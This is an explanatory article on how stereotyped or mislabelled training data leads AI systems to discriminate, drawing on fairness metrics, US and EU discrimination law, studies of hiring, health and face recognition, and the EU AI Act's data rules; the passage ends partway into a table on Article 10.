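# Bias and discrimination from stereotyped training data, and the use of dataset quality rules to prevent it

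## What bias and discrimination mean, in statistics and in law

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic tendency of a system to treat or describe some groups of people differently from others. Much of it comes from data. Developers usually build an AI system by fitting a model to examples, which are records of what people have decided, written or photographed. If those records contain stereotypes or reflect past unequal treatment, the model can reproduce them when it screens job applicants, scores borrowers, flags welfare claims, ranks patients or answers everyday questions. One remedy is to regulate the data. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, sets quality requirements for the datasets used to develop systems for sensitive uses. Whether such rules can prevent discrimination depends partly on what "discrimination" means, and statisticians and lawyers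 define it differently.

### A hiring example

Suppose a firm's recruitment records show that 100 men and 100 women applied in the past, and that its managers hired 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The firm now trains a model to copy those decisions and plans to use it to screen the next applicants.

The 200 records are the training data, the examples the developer uses to fit the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output). Each record has a label, here "hired" or "rejected", the answer the model learns to reproduce. It also has features, the facts about an applicant that the model may use, such as a degree, years of experience or a previous job. Sex, ethnicity, age and disability are protected attributes, meaning that the law forbids discrimination based on them.

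The firm could leave sex out of the features, but this achieves little if the other features reveal it. A degree from a women's college, a long break in employment or a netball club on the CV can each act as a proxy, a feature or combination of features from which one can infer the protected attribute. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", because the deleted attribute remains in the data indirectly.

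The labels record what the managers decided, which may not match who would have done the job well. A model that reproduces every label scores perfectly on a test against the firm's own records, whatever the managers' reasons were. Nine US agencies listed historical bias, unrepresentative datasets and other errors as sources of discrimination in automated systems in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). Each of these faults affects a model differently.

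### Selection rates, base rates and error rates

The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is 0.50 for the men and 0.30 for the women. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the model repeats these rates among new applicants. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. If the firm wants people who will do the job well, the base rate is the share of men, or of women, who would do it well.

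The firm's records do not contain that number, because the firm can see how the people it hired perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Suppose 45 of the 50 men and 27 of the 30 women it hired were suited to the job, and 5 of the 50 men it rejected would have been. The records would be the same whether 23 or only 3 of the 70 women it rejected would have been suited.

| | Men | Women, if 23 of those rejected were suited | Women, if 3 of those rejected were suited |
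|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Base rate | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
| False negative rate | 5/50 = 10% | 23/50 = 46% | 3/30 = 10% |
| False positive rate | 5/50 = 10% | 3/50 = 6% | 3/70 = 4% |

The false negative rate is the share of suited people the firm rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuited people it hires. If the managers missed 23 suited women, they turned away almost half of the women who could do the job and only a tenth of the men who could. If they missed 3, a suited applicant had the same chance of being hired whatever their sex, and most of the gap in hiring follows from the gap in base rates. Even then, the base rates may result from past injustice, such as women having less access to the training the job requires, and the statistics in the table cannot show whether they do.

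Researchers have built competing definitions of fairness from these quantities. Statistical parity, as Ferrara defines it, requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. These definitions generally conflict when base rates differ between groups, which is one reason a single standard for "unbiased" data is hard to write.

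### Four things people call bias

In everyday argument, "bias" can mean a statistical difference, an error, a stereotype or unlawful discrimination. The hiring example may involve all four, but each can occur without the others.

A statistical difference is a gap between groups in the rate of some outcome. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, gives a small example in its *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*. An employer hires 3 of 20 men (15%) and 1 of 10 women (10%). If those four were the best applicants, the employer made no error. The gap could also easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence of stereotyping, and the EEOC would not pursue it without further evidence.

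An error is a wrong decision about a particular person. For example, CV-reading software might garble an old file format that men and women use equally often, and so reject good applicants of both sexes at the same rate. These errors harm the applicants and the employer, but they have nothing to do with sex.

In data, a stereotype is an association between a group and a trait or role that appears more often than chance would predict, whether or not it is accurate. A collection of novels in which nearly every nurse is a woman contains a stereotype, even if the proportion is the same in real hospitals. Someone has to use the novels for some purpose before the stereotype can affect a decision about a person.

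A single decision can be unlawful discrimination even if it is not part of a pattern. Suppose a manager rejects an applicant out of dislike for her religion, without reading the rest of her file. The manager has discriminated against her even if the file would have shown that she could not do the job, which would make the rejection accurate as a prediction. If the firm hires people of her faith as often as anyone else, an audit of its hiring rates would not reveal the discrimination.

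### The four-fifths rule

Dividing the women's selection rate by the men's gives a quick measure of the gap in the hiring example, 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) and other US federal agencies adopted, a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means a substantially lower rate of selection for a group defined by race, sex or ethnicity. The firm's ratio is well below the four-fifths threshold. Since it hired 50% of the men, it would have had to hire 40 of the 100 women to reach it.

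A ratio of 0.6 does not establish much. The EEOC describes four-fifths as a "rule of thumb" for directing its attention to serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition. A ratio below four-fifths supports a first inference and a request for more information. It does not show why the rates differ or whether anyone intended the difference, and the employer may still be able to justify the practice. In the example, the ratio is 0.6 whether the managers overlooked 23 suited women or 3.

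The ratio also does not account for the number of applicants. If the firm had considered only ten men and ten women and hired five and three, the ratio would still be 0.6, but giving one man's job to a woman would have made the rates equal. The EEOC gives a similar example in which an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 75%, but one different hire would put the Black rate (20%) above the white rate (18.75%), so the agency would not assume adverse impact. With 100 men and 100 women, chance would produce a gap as wide as the firm's less than 1% of the time.

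A selection procedure can also pass the test and still be found to have adverse impact. Suppose that an arrest-record check disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 94%, which passes, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The EEOC would treat this as adverse impact if the sample were large enough. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), which applied the rule to hiring software, warned employers that complying with it might not be sufficient and that courts often use tests of statistical significance instead.

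Ferrara argues more generally that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. He proposes a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group and identifies groups too small to support a conclusion. This matters most for combinations of attributes, because every further division of the data leaves fewer people in each group. In its older answers, the EEOC had seen no obligation to compare such subgroups, but in 2023 it wrote that a tool could have an adverse impact on, for example, Asian women.

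The rule's official standing is now in doubt. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that this opinion doesn't amend the statute or bind the courts. The EEOC still plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines, which would not change how other agencies apply them. National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The federal personnel office has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The ratio will remain in use even if the EEOC rescinds its part, because fairness auditors also apply it well outside US employment law.

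### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, in EU law, occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. It would clearly be direct discrimination if the firm's model subtracted points from every application marked "female". Motive is irrelevant, so a manager who rejects women out of concern for their safety still discriminates. Direct discrimination can occur even when the attribute itself isn't mentioned. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1990 that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. The closest US term is disparate treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination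 Protections*, from the attorneys general of fourteen US states, gives a ban on women police officers as a clear example of disparate treatment. American lawyers define disparate treatment by intention, so when a model is involved, one has to look for the intention among the people who built or used it.

In EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Suppose the firm's model marks down anyone who has spent two years out of work. More women than men take such breaks to raise children, so the firm would have to justify the criterion. EU legislation sets no numerical threshold like four-fifths for the disadvantage. The closest US term is disparate impact. The Supreme Court read it into Title VII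 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where diploma and test requirements excluded Black workers and had no significant relation to the job. The EEOC asks three questions: whether a practice has a disparate impact, whether the employer can show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and whether a less discriminatory alternative is available. An employer that bought its software from a vendor may still have to answer these questions. Courts disagree about how demanding the justification should be.

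The four-fifths calculation is not limited to disparate-impact claims. Ogletree, an employment law firm, describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method rather than a third theory of discrimination, and data can also help prove disparate treatment.

### Harms of allocation and harms of portrayal

The hiring example is about who gets a job. Researchers call the unfair denial of jobs, loans, housing or medical care a harm of allocation. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, warns of this kind of harm in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), where she writes that tools designed with data that don't adequately reflect all workers can shut out qualified people because of race, sex, ethnicity or disability.

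Harms of portrayal, which researchers also call representational harms, come from how a system depicts a group. The depiction may be demeaning, as when an image generator draws criminals mostly as members of one ethnic minority. It may also be inaccurate without insulting anyone in particular, as when a chatbot makes every engineer in its stories a man.

The firm's screening model could keep women from getting jobs, even though it produces only a score and portrays no one. The chatbot's stories deprive no identifiable person of a job. Researchers measure bias in them by counting associations in the text, because there are no favourable decisions from which to calculate selection rates. Much of this harm also falls outside discrimination law, which deals mainly with access to work, housing, credit and services. But if the firm asks a language model to rank its applicants, an association between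 men and engineering that previously affected only stories may begin to affect who gets an interview.

### Four views of the remedy

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what the law and developers should do. Four positions stand out:

1. Regulate the data: the law should require developers to find and correct faults in their datasets before a model learns from them, as Article 10 of the EU AI Act does.
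2. Judge the results: the law should hold those who build and use a system responsible for unjustified differences in its outcomes, whatever data went into it, a principle that Burrows and the State Attorneys General defend.
3. Refuse to correct for group differences: the law should protect individuals from unequal treatment and should not push anyone to even out results between groups, because, as the Office of Legal Counsel argues about race, doing so is itself discrimination.
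4. Do not rely on better data: discrimination also arises from the goals people set for a system and the institutions that use it, so cleaner datasets cannot be the main protection against it.

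## How faults in training data lead to unequal treatment

Faults in training data lead to unequal treatment in at least five ways. A model may learn associations between words, reproduce biased labels, fit a small group badly, rely on proxies for an attribute that its developer removed, or generate outputs that later become its training data. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Collecting more data about a neglected group helps if the dataset had too few examples of it, but may have no effect or even do harm if the labels for that group are wrong.

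### Associations in text and images

Language models learn from which words appear together. A common measure of how strongly two words go together is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often the words occur in the same sentence with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of sentences that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. Suppose that in a million sentences, "nurse" occurs in 1,000 and "she" in 100,000. If the words were unrelated, a tenth of the "nurse" sentences, or 100, would also contain "she", and the pair would score zero. If 300 do, the pair occurs three times as often as expected by chance and scores log₂(3), or about 1.58. If "he" occurs in 200,000 sentences, 200 of them would contain "nurse" if the words were unrelated. If only 100 do, that pair scores log₂(0.5),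 or −1.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) exaggerates links between rare words. Two words that each occur once, in the same sentence, score log₂(1,000,000), almost 20. The score is also calculated only from the text, so it cannot show whether an association holds in the real world.

Developers train language models to predict words, and "she" is often the better guess in sentences about nurses, so the models learn the association without calculating PMI directly. Researchers first measured the effect at scale in word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of several hundred numbers and gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that a standard way of training Word2Vec, Google's widely used embedding, in effect compresses a table of PMI scores.

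In the most famous test, from 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used Word2Vec to complete analogies. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) recounts that the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" produced "homemaker". This result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Malvina Nissim and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that analogy programs usually exclude the words in the question from the possible answers, so "computer programmer" could not be the answer for women.

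Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published a more robust test in 2017. It takes a word's average similarity to one set of words and subtracts its average similarity to another. Names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were. The researchers also scored 50 occupations by how much closer they were to female words than to male ones. The scores had a correlation of about 0.90 with the percentage of workers in each occupation who were women. Much of what the embedding contained about gender and work therefore accurately reflected who held which jobs in the United States.

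That result leaves open whether online stereotypes simply reflect the world. Age can be used to check this because people's true ages are on record. US census data show no clear age difference between working women and working men. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), published in *Nature*, compared these data with nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and with nine language models.

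Their largest set of images came from Google, where they searched for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and kept the top 100 images for each. They hired 6,392 people to judge the sex and age of the faces. Three people judged each face, choosing from seven age bands. On average, the women appeared younger than the men by 0.37 of a band in ordinary Google searches and by 0.71 of a band on Wikipedia. People may misjudge women's ages, so the researchers also used dated photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on the film database IMDb, 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia and 5.4 years younger in Google Images.

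The comparison with the census is coarser because the researchers had official ages by sex only for five broad industries, so they averaged the images for 867 occupations into those five groups. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every census year they examined, yet Google's images showed men as older.

The pattern in text was similar. The researchers measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, associated each of the 3,495 categories with men and with old age. The two measures had a correlation of 0.87, and eight other models gave similar results.

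Guilbeault and his co-authors then ran two experiments to see whether the distortion affects judgements about people. In the first, 459 Americans searched Google Images. Some searched for occupations, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Those who had picked a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than the control group's, and those who had picked a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. Since participants chose their own pictures, part of this difference may come from what they already believed. Even the control group guessed 2.15 years younger for jobs they associated with women. The image search widened this gap by a further 0.84 years.

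In the second experiment, in June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, under male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The CVs with women's names described people who were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to score the CVs out of 100, older applicants scored higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's, by about 0.04 points per year, or 1.2 points over thirty years. This difference is small, but it could decide the order of closely matched applicants. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men.

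ChatGPT invented these CVs, whereas real applicants state their own experience. Guilbeault and colleagues also could not trace the effect to particular training data, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o mini's training data. To test that link directly, researchers have to change the training text and see whether the model also changes.

### Labels that record the wrong thing

In the hiring example, a model would learn the managers' mistakes from the labels. A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. American health systems used an algorithm with this fault to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's inner workings.

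The extra care included dedicated nurses and additional appointments for people with complex health needs. It was expensive, so hospitals used a risk score to decide who got it. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them. Tools of this type assess about 200 million Americans each year, according to industry estimates.

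The researchers obtained the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

The problem came from the label, because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict health care costs as a stand-in for health needs. Costs are easy to obtain from insurance claims, and sicker people generally have higher costs. But patients who have trouble getting care generate fewer bills. According to NIHCM, a US health research foundation, spending was lower for Black patients than for white patients at the same level of health. The trade publication Healthcare Dive put the difference at an average of $1,801 a year. The algorithm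 predicted costs well, so testing it against that label would not have revealed the problem.

Some obvious checks would also have missed the bias. Without any adjustment for health, Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. They also made up 17.7% of the patients who qualified automatically but only about 12% of the sample, so they were selected at a higher rate than white patients, and a four-fifths calculation would have shown no disadvantage to them. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with the same algorithm score, using a measure the algorithm had not been built to predict. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

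The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked. The manufacturer and the researchers built a version that predicted a combination of costs and chronic illnesses. It reduced the bias by 84% according to NIHCM, or 86% according to Chicago Booth. They did this by changing what the model predicted, without collecting data on more Black patients.

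### Groups with too few examples

Training usually minimises the average error across all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose that 95% of the faces in a dataset have lighter skin and 5% have darker skin. A model that gets 2% of the lighter faces and 30% of the darker faces wrong has an average error of only 3.4%. If the two groups were the same size, the same model would have an average error of 16%, and improving its accuracy on darker faces would lower that average much more.

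*Gender Shades* is the standard example. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first examined two existing collections of test images and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first collection. The two researchers therefore built their own, with official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined the skin types. The error rates were as follows:

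| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The programs' overall accuracy, between 87.9% and 93.7%, hid these differences. Poor photographs probably don't explain the gap. The pictures from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, but the gap was just as wide for the South African pictures, which were consistent and of high quality. Every mistake that Microsoft's program made on the South African faces involved a darker-skinned woman.

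Underrepresentation is a plausible explanation, but the test could not confirm it because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might not be the whole cause, since darker skin may go together with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the training data.

Later tests found large improvements, but gaps remained. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the audit in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms, which check whether two pictures show the same person. False matches were often 10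 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others, though some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable gap when searching large collections. Many algorithms had high rates of false matches for East Asian faces, but several algorithms from China did well on them. This suggests, but does not prove, that the faces in the training data made a difference.

### Proxies for a missing attribute

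As in the hiring example, a model can recover a deleted attribute from proxies without being instructed to. If the labels favour men, any feature that distinguishes men from women helps to predict the labels.

Amazon's attempt to automate recruitment is the best-known case. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The programs marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on the CVs of male engineers.

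Amazon's engineers made the programs neutral to the terms they had found, but they could not be sure that other terms would not have the same effect. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but people who had worked on it told Reuters that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The public account rests largely on these anonymous sources, because Amazon did not release the programs or the data. By that account, several faults occurred together, since women were also scarce in the data and patterns in past applications set the standard for a good applicant.

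A list of forbidden features is not enough, because a reviewer would spot "women's chess club" but could miss a verb such as "executed", which appears to have nothing to do with sex. Ferrara describes an even harder case to detect, in which a model uses one proxy in a group's favour and another against it. The two effects cancel out in the selection rates, but individual members of the group still gain or lose depending on which proxy applies to them.

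### Outputs that become data

In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the records that its next version learns from. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records show 51 crimes in one and 49 in the other. Each day, a program sends all ten patrols to the district with more recorded crime, and each patrol records one crime. After ten days, the records show 151 crimes in the first district and 49 in the second. The records are now much less representative of crime in the two districts, even though every new entry is accurate.

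In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac took a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a predictive policing product, and ran it on drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded. Survey data suggested that drug use was about equally common across racial groups, but the algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at roughly twice the rate for white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20% more crime in the places the algorithm chose, and fed those discoveries back into it. The algorithm predicted a growing share of crime in those same places. This was a simulation of how the algorithm handles such records, and the size of the effect depends on the assumed 20%.

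Hiring can create a less visible feedback loop. When a firm's model rejects well-suited women, they never produce the performance records that would correct it. Ferrara describes a related process in networks, where recommendations make people who are already well placed more visible and marginalize others further. Language models could also form a loop, since people publish what these models write and developers collect published text for training. Guilbeault and colleagues measured distortion in ChatGPT's output but did not trace that output into later training data.

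### Which faults do the most damage

These cases cannot show which route matters most, because each involves a different system. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared three of the routes by deliberately creating the faults, but did not test word associations or feedback loops.

They used seven datasets that are popular in fairness research:

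- Adult, from the 1994 US census, for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000
- Compas, on whether US defendants reoffend
- Crime, on whether US communities have low rates of violent crime
- Folktables, on employment, from US Census Bureau surveys
- German, on whether loan applicants are creditworthy
- NIH, a collection of chest X-rays
- Fitzpatrick17k, photographs of skin conditions

The Adult dataset is used for two of the eight tasks, one comparing men with women and the other comparing married with unmarried people. In each task, the disadvantaged group is the one with the lower base rate of the favourable outcome. In the two medical datasets, the "favourable" prediction is that the patient has a disease, because that prediction leads to care.

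The researchers trained three standard types of model on the tables and neural networks on the images, and ran each experiment ten times. None of the models received the protected attribute as an input. The researchers damaged only the training and validation data, and tested every model on a random sample of the original dataset. The test set had to stay intact because a model that copies the bias would look accurate if the test labels were flipped too.

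To simulate underrepresentation, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To simulate label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. For proxies, they measured how well a separate model could infer the protected attribute from the other features, then deleted the most revealing features one at a time. They defined proxy strength as the probability that this model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the features reveal the attribute perfectly.

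The main outcome was the gap between the groups' true positive rates. This rate is the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the model correctly identifies, or one minus the false negative rate. A gap of 0.20 means that the rate is 20 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group. The last two rows of the table give the gaps for neural networks, and the other rows give them for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the gap with the original data.

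| Task | Original data | Group removed entirely | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.08 | 0.21* | 0.21* | 0.55* | 0.93 |
| Adult (marital status) | 0.36 | 0.29* | 0.43* | 0.63* | 0.99 |
| Compas (race) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (race) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67* | 0.98 |
| Folktables (race) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
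| German (age) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25* | 0.79 |
| NIH (sex) | 0.01 | 0.06* | 0.09* | 0.48* | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin type) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.28* | 0.89 |

Even removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data did not significantly change the gap in any of the eight tasks, and removing the whole group significantly widened it in only two. One of those increases was large. With no women in the Adult training data, the share of high-earning women whom the model identified dropped from 53% to 41%. With a random forest, a more flexible type of model, it dropped from 54% to 34%.

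In the marital status task, leaving out the disadvantaged group narrowed the gap, likely because the base rates differ. About 45% of the married people in the data earned more than $50,000, compared with only 7% of the unmarried people. A model trained on both groups can learn to treat features typical of unmarried people as signs of lower income, whereas a model trained only on married people predicts everyone's income from patterns in a group where high incomes are more common.

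Changing the labels did far more damage. Flipping only 20% of the favourable labels significantly widened the gap in four of the eight tasks. In the Adult data, this reduced the share of high-earning women whom the model identified from 53% to 40%. Flipping all the labels reduced it to 5%, while the share for men stayed at about 60%. In the chest X-rays, with all the labels flipped, the model found only 3% of disease cases in women.

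Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two faults. With 20% of the labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether made the gap smaller in six of the eight tasks. They conclude that adding people from a neglected group without checking their labels can do more harm than good. The evidence for this is weaker than for their other findings, because in five of those six tasks the difference was smaller than its variation between runs, and only the marital status result stands out clearly.

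### Why wrong labels need proxies

Wrong labels did the most damage where proxies were strong. The four tasks with a proxy strength above 0.9 had the four widest gaps when all the labels were flipped. Compas and Folktables, both below 0.7, had no significant change in the gap. When the researchers deleted the most revealing features from the Adult data, the same number of flipped labels produced a smaller gap.

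A model trained on biased hiring decisions can discriminate more than the managers who made them if the CVs reveal sex. Suppose a firm's managers considered 50 men and 50 women who had equally strong CVs and were all suited to the job. They hired all the men but wrongly rejected 30 of the women. If nothing in the CVs reveals sex, a model trained on these decisions has to give all 100 applicants the same score. That score is 0.70, because the managers hired 70 of them, so with a cut-off of 0.50 the model recommends everyone. If every woman's CV mentions a women's club, the model can instead give the men a score of 50/50, or 1.00, and the women 20/50, or 0.40. It then recommends every man and no women, even though the managers hired 20 women.

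Underrepresentation does not necessarily have this effect. If the firm had lost 40 of the women's files but labelled the other 10 correctly, a strong CV would still predict success for both sexes. If the same qualities make men and women suitable, the model can learn from the men's files how to judge the women. This is probably why removing people had so little effect in most of these datasets.

Wrong labels can do harm even when the proxies are weak. If the managers had rejected enough strong applicants to pull the shared score below 0.50, the model would have rejected the men too. Similarly, when the researchers flipped all of the Black defendants' favourable labels in Compas, the share of people correctly predicted not to reoffend fell from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white defendants. The gap barely changed because the model had become much worse for both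 groups. With another type of model, both rates fell to zero, so the gap was also zero.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* concludes that when a label is only a stand-in for the outcome that matters, adding a feature can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the outcome. For instance, neighbourhood may predict arrests because of where the police patrol, even if it does little to predict who commits crimes. The paper applies the same reasoning to the health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

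### Where the ranking may not hold

The faults in the experiment are not directly comparable, because removing 80% of a group and flipping 20% of its labels are different kinds of damage, and nobody knows how often each occurs in practice. The original datasets may also contain biased labels, which would then be in the test sets too. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that they call the test sets "unbiased" only in the sense that they added no further faults. Developers can likewise miss label bias when their test data share it. The researchers propose a set of measurements, the Data Bias Profile, to help detect such faults.

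They also warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When good data on a disadvantaged group is scarce, they recommend reserving that data for testing, because a developer cannot measure errors for a group that is missing from the test set.

Face recognition, which Ceccon and colleagues did not test, is the clearest case in which underrepresentation could matter more. Most of their tasks used tables, where a feature such as years of education may predict income in much the same way for everyone. A face recognition model has to learn which small differences distinguish one person from another, and the differences that help in one population may be less useful in another. Their results on X-rays and skin photographs weakly support this. In both, after they removed the disadvantaged group from the training data, its accuracy fell behind the other group's by a small but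 significant amount. Face recognition labels also simply identify the person in the picture, which leaves less room for the prejudice or unequal access that distorts hiring decisions and medical bills. Because the model has fewer biased labels to copy, its errors are more likely to depend on which faces it learned from.

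## The case for regulating training data

Supporters of data rules want developers to find and correct faults like these before training a model on the data. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes this a legal duty for systems that sort job applications, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. In July 2026, days before the duty was due to take effect for these systems, the EU postponed it to December 2027.

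### Why check the data before a system is in use

A rejected job applicant usually does not know how the software scored other people, which features counted against her or whose records the developer used to build it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as one reason for the law that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether someone who applied for a job or a benefit was unfairly disadvantaged. In the hiring example, even the firm could not tell from its own records whether its managers had overlooked 23 suitable women or 3, and an applicant who sued would know less than the firm.

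The developer is better placed to correct bias because it has the data, can examine all of it at once, and can make corrections before the system affects anyone. American hospitals were already using the health care algorithm when Obermeyer and his colleagues found its fault. The manufacturer could improve the next version, but the patients whom the old one had passed over had already missed care.

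Research on how AI developers work also supports checking data early. For a 2021 study of "data cascades", problems in data that cause failures later on, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and several African countries. They found that 92% had experienced at least one. Practitioners often discovered the failures long after the original mistake, and the researchers judged many of them avoidable. The study covered failures of every kind, so it does not show how much discrimination early checks would prevent.

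Many systems can also be trained on the same dataset, so correcting bad labels in a widely used one could help every developer who uses it afterwards. Bernard Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that machine learning researchers were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, most of which came from a small number of institutions. The same year, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues urged developers of language models to curate and document their text instead of using whatever they find on the web, and to collect no more than they can document.

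EU legislators give their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the relevant ones on its page *Article 10 Data and Data Governance*. In recital 67, legislators describe good data as vital to preventing a system from becoming a source of unlawful discrimination. They warn that biases in historical data can grow as a system's outputs shape its later inputs, amplifying existing discrimination, particularly against vulnerable groups such as ethnic minorities. They add in recital 68 that developers need access to good data, for instance through a shared European space for health records. They insist on privacy throughout a system's life in recital 69, and in recital 70 they allow an exception for sensitive data where a provider strictly needs it to find and correct bias.

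The recitals contain no estimate of how much discrimination better data would prevent, or at what cost. The experiments by Ceccon and colleagues offer some support for regulating data, because wrong labels did a great deal of damage in them, and recital 67 expressly includes labels in the data that providers should get right. The experiments also suggest that a provider might achieve little by only adding more people from a neglected group.

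### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive and those in certain regulated products. Its first paragraph covers training data, the validation data developers use to tune a model's settings, and the testing data they use to check the finished system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current text.

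The second paragraph lists eight matters a provider must address when managing these datasets. A provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

| Article 10(2) | What the provider must deal with | In the hiring example |
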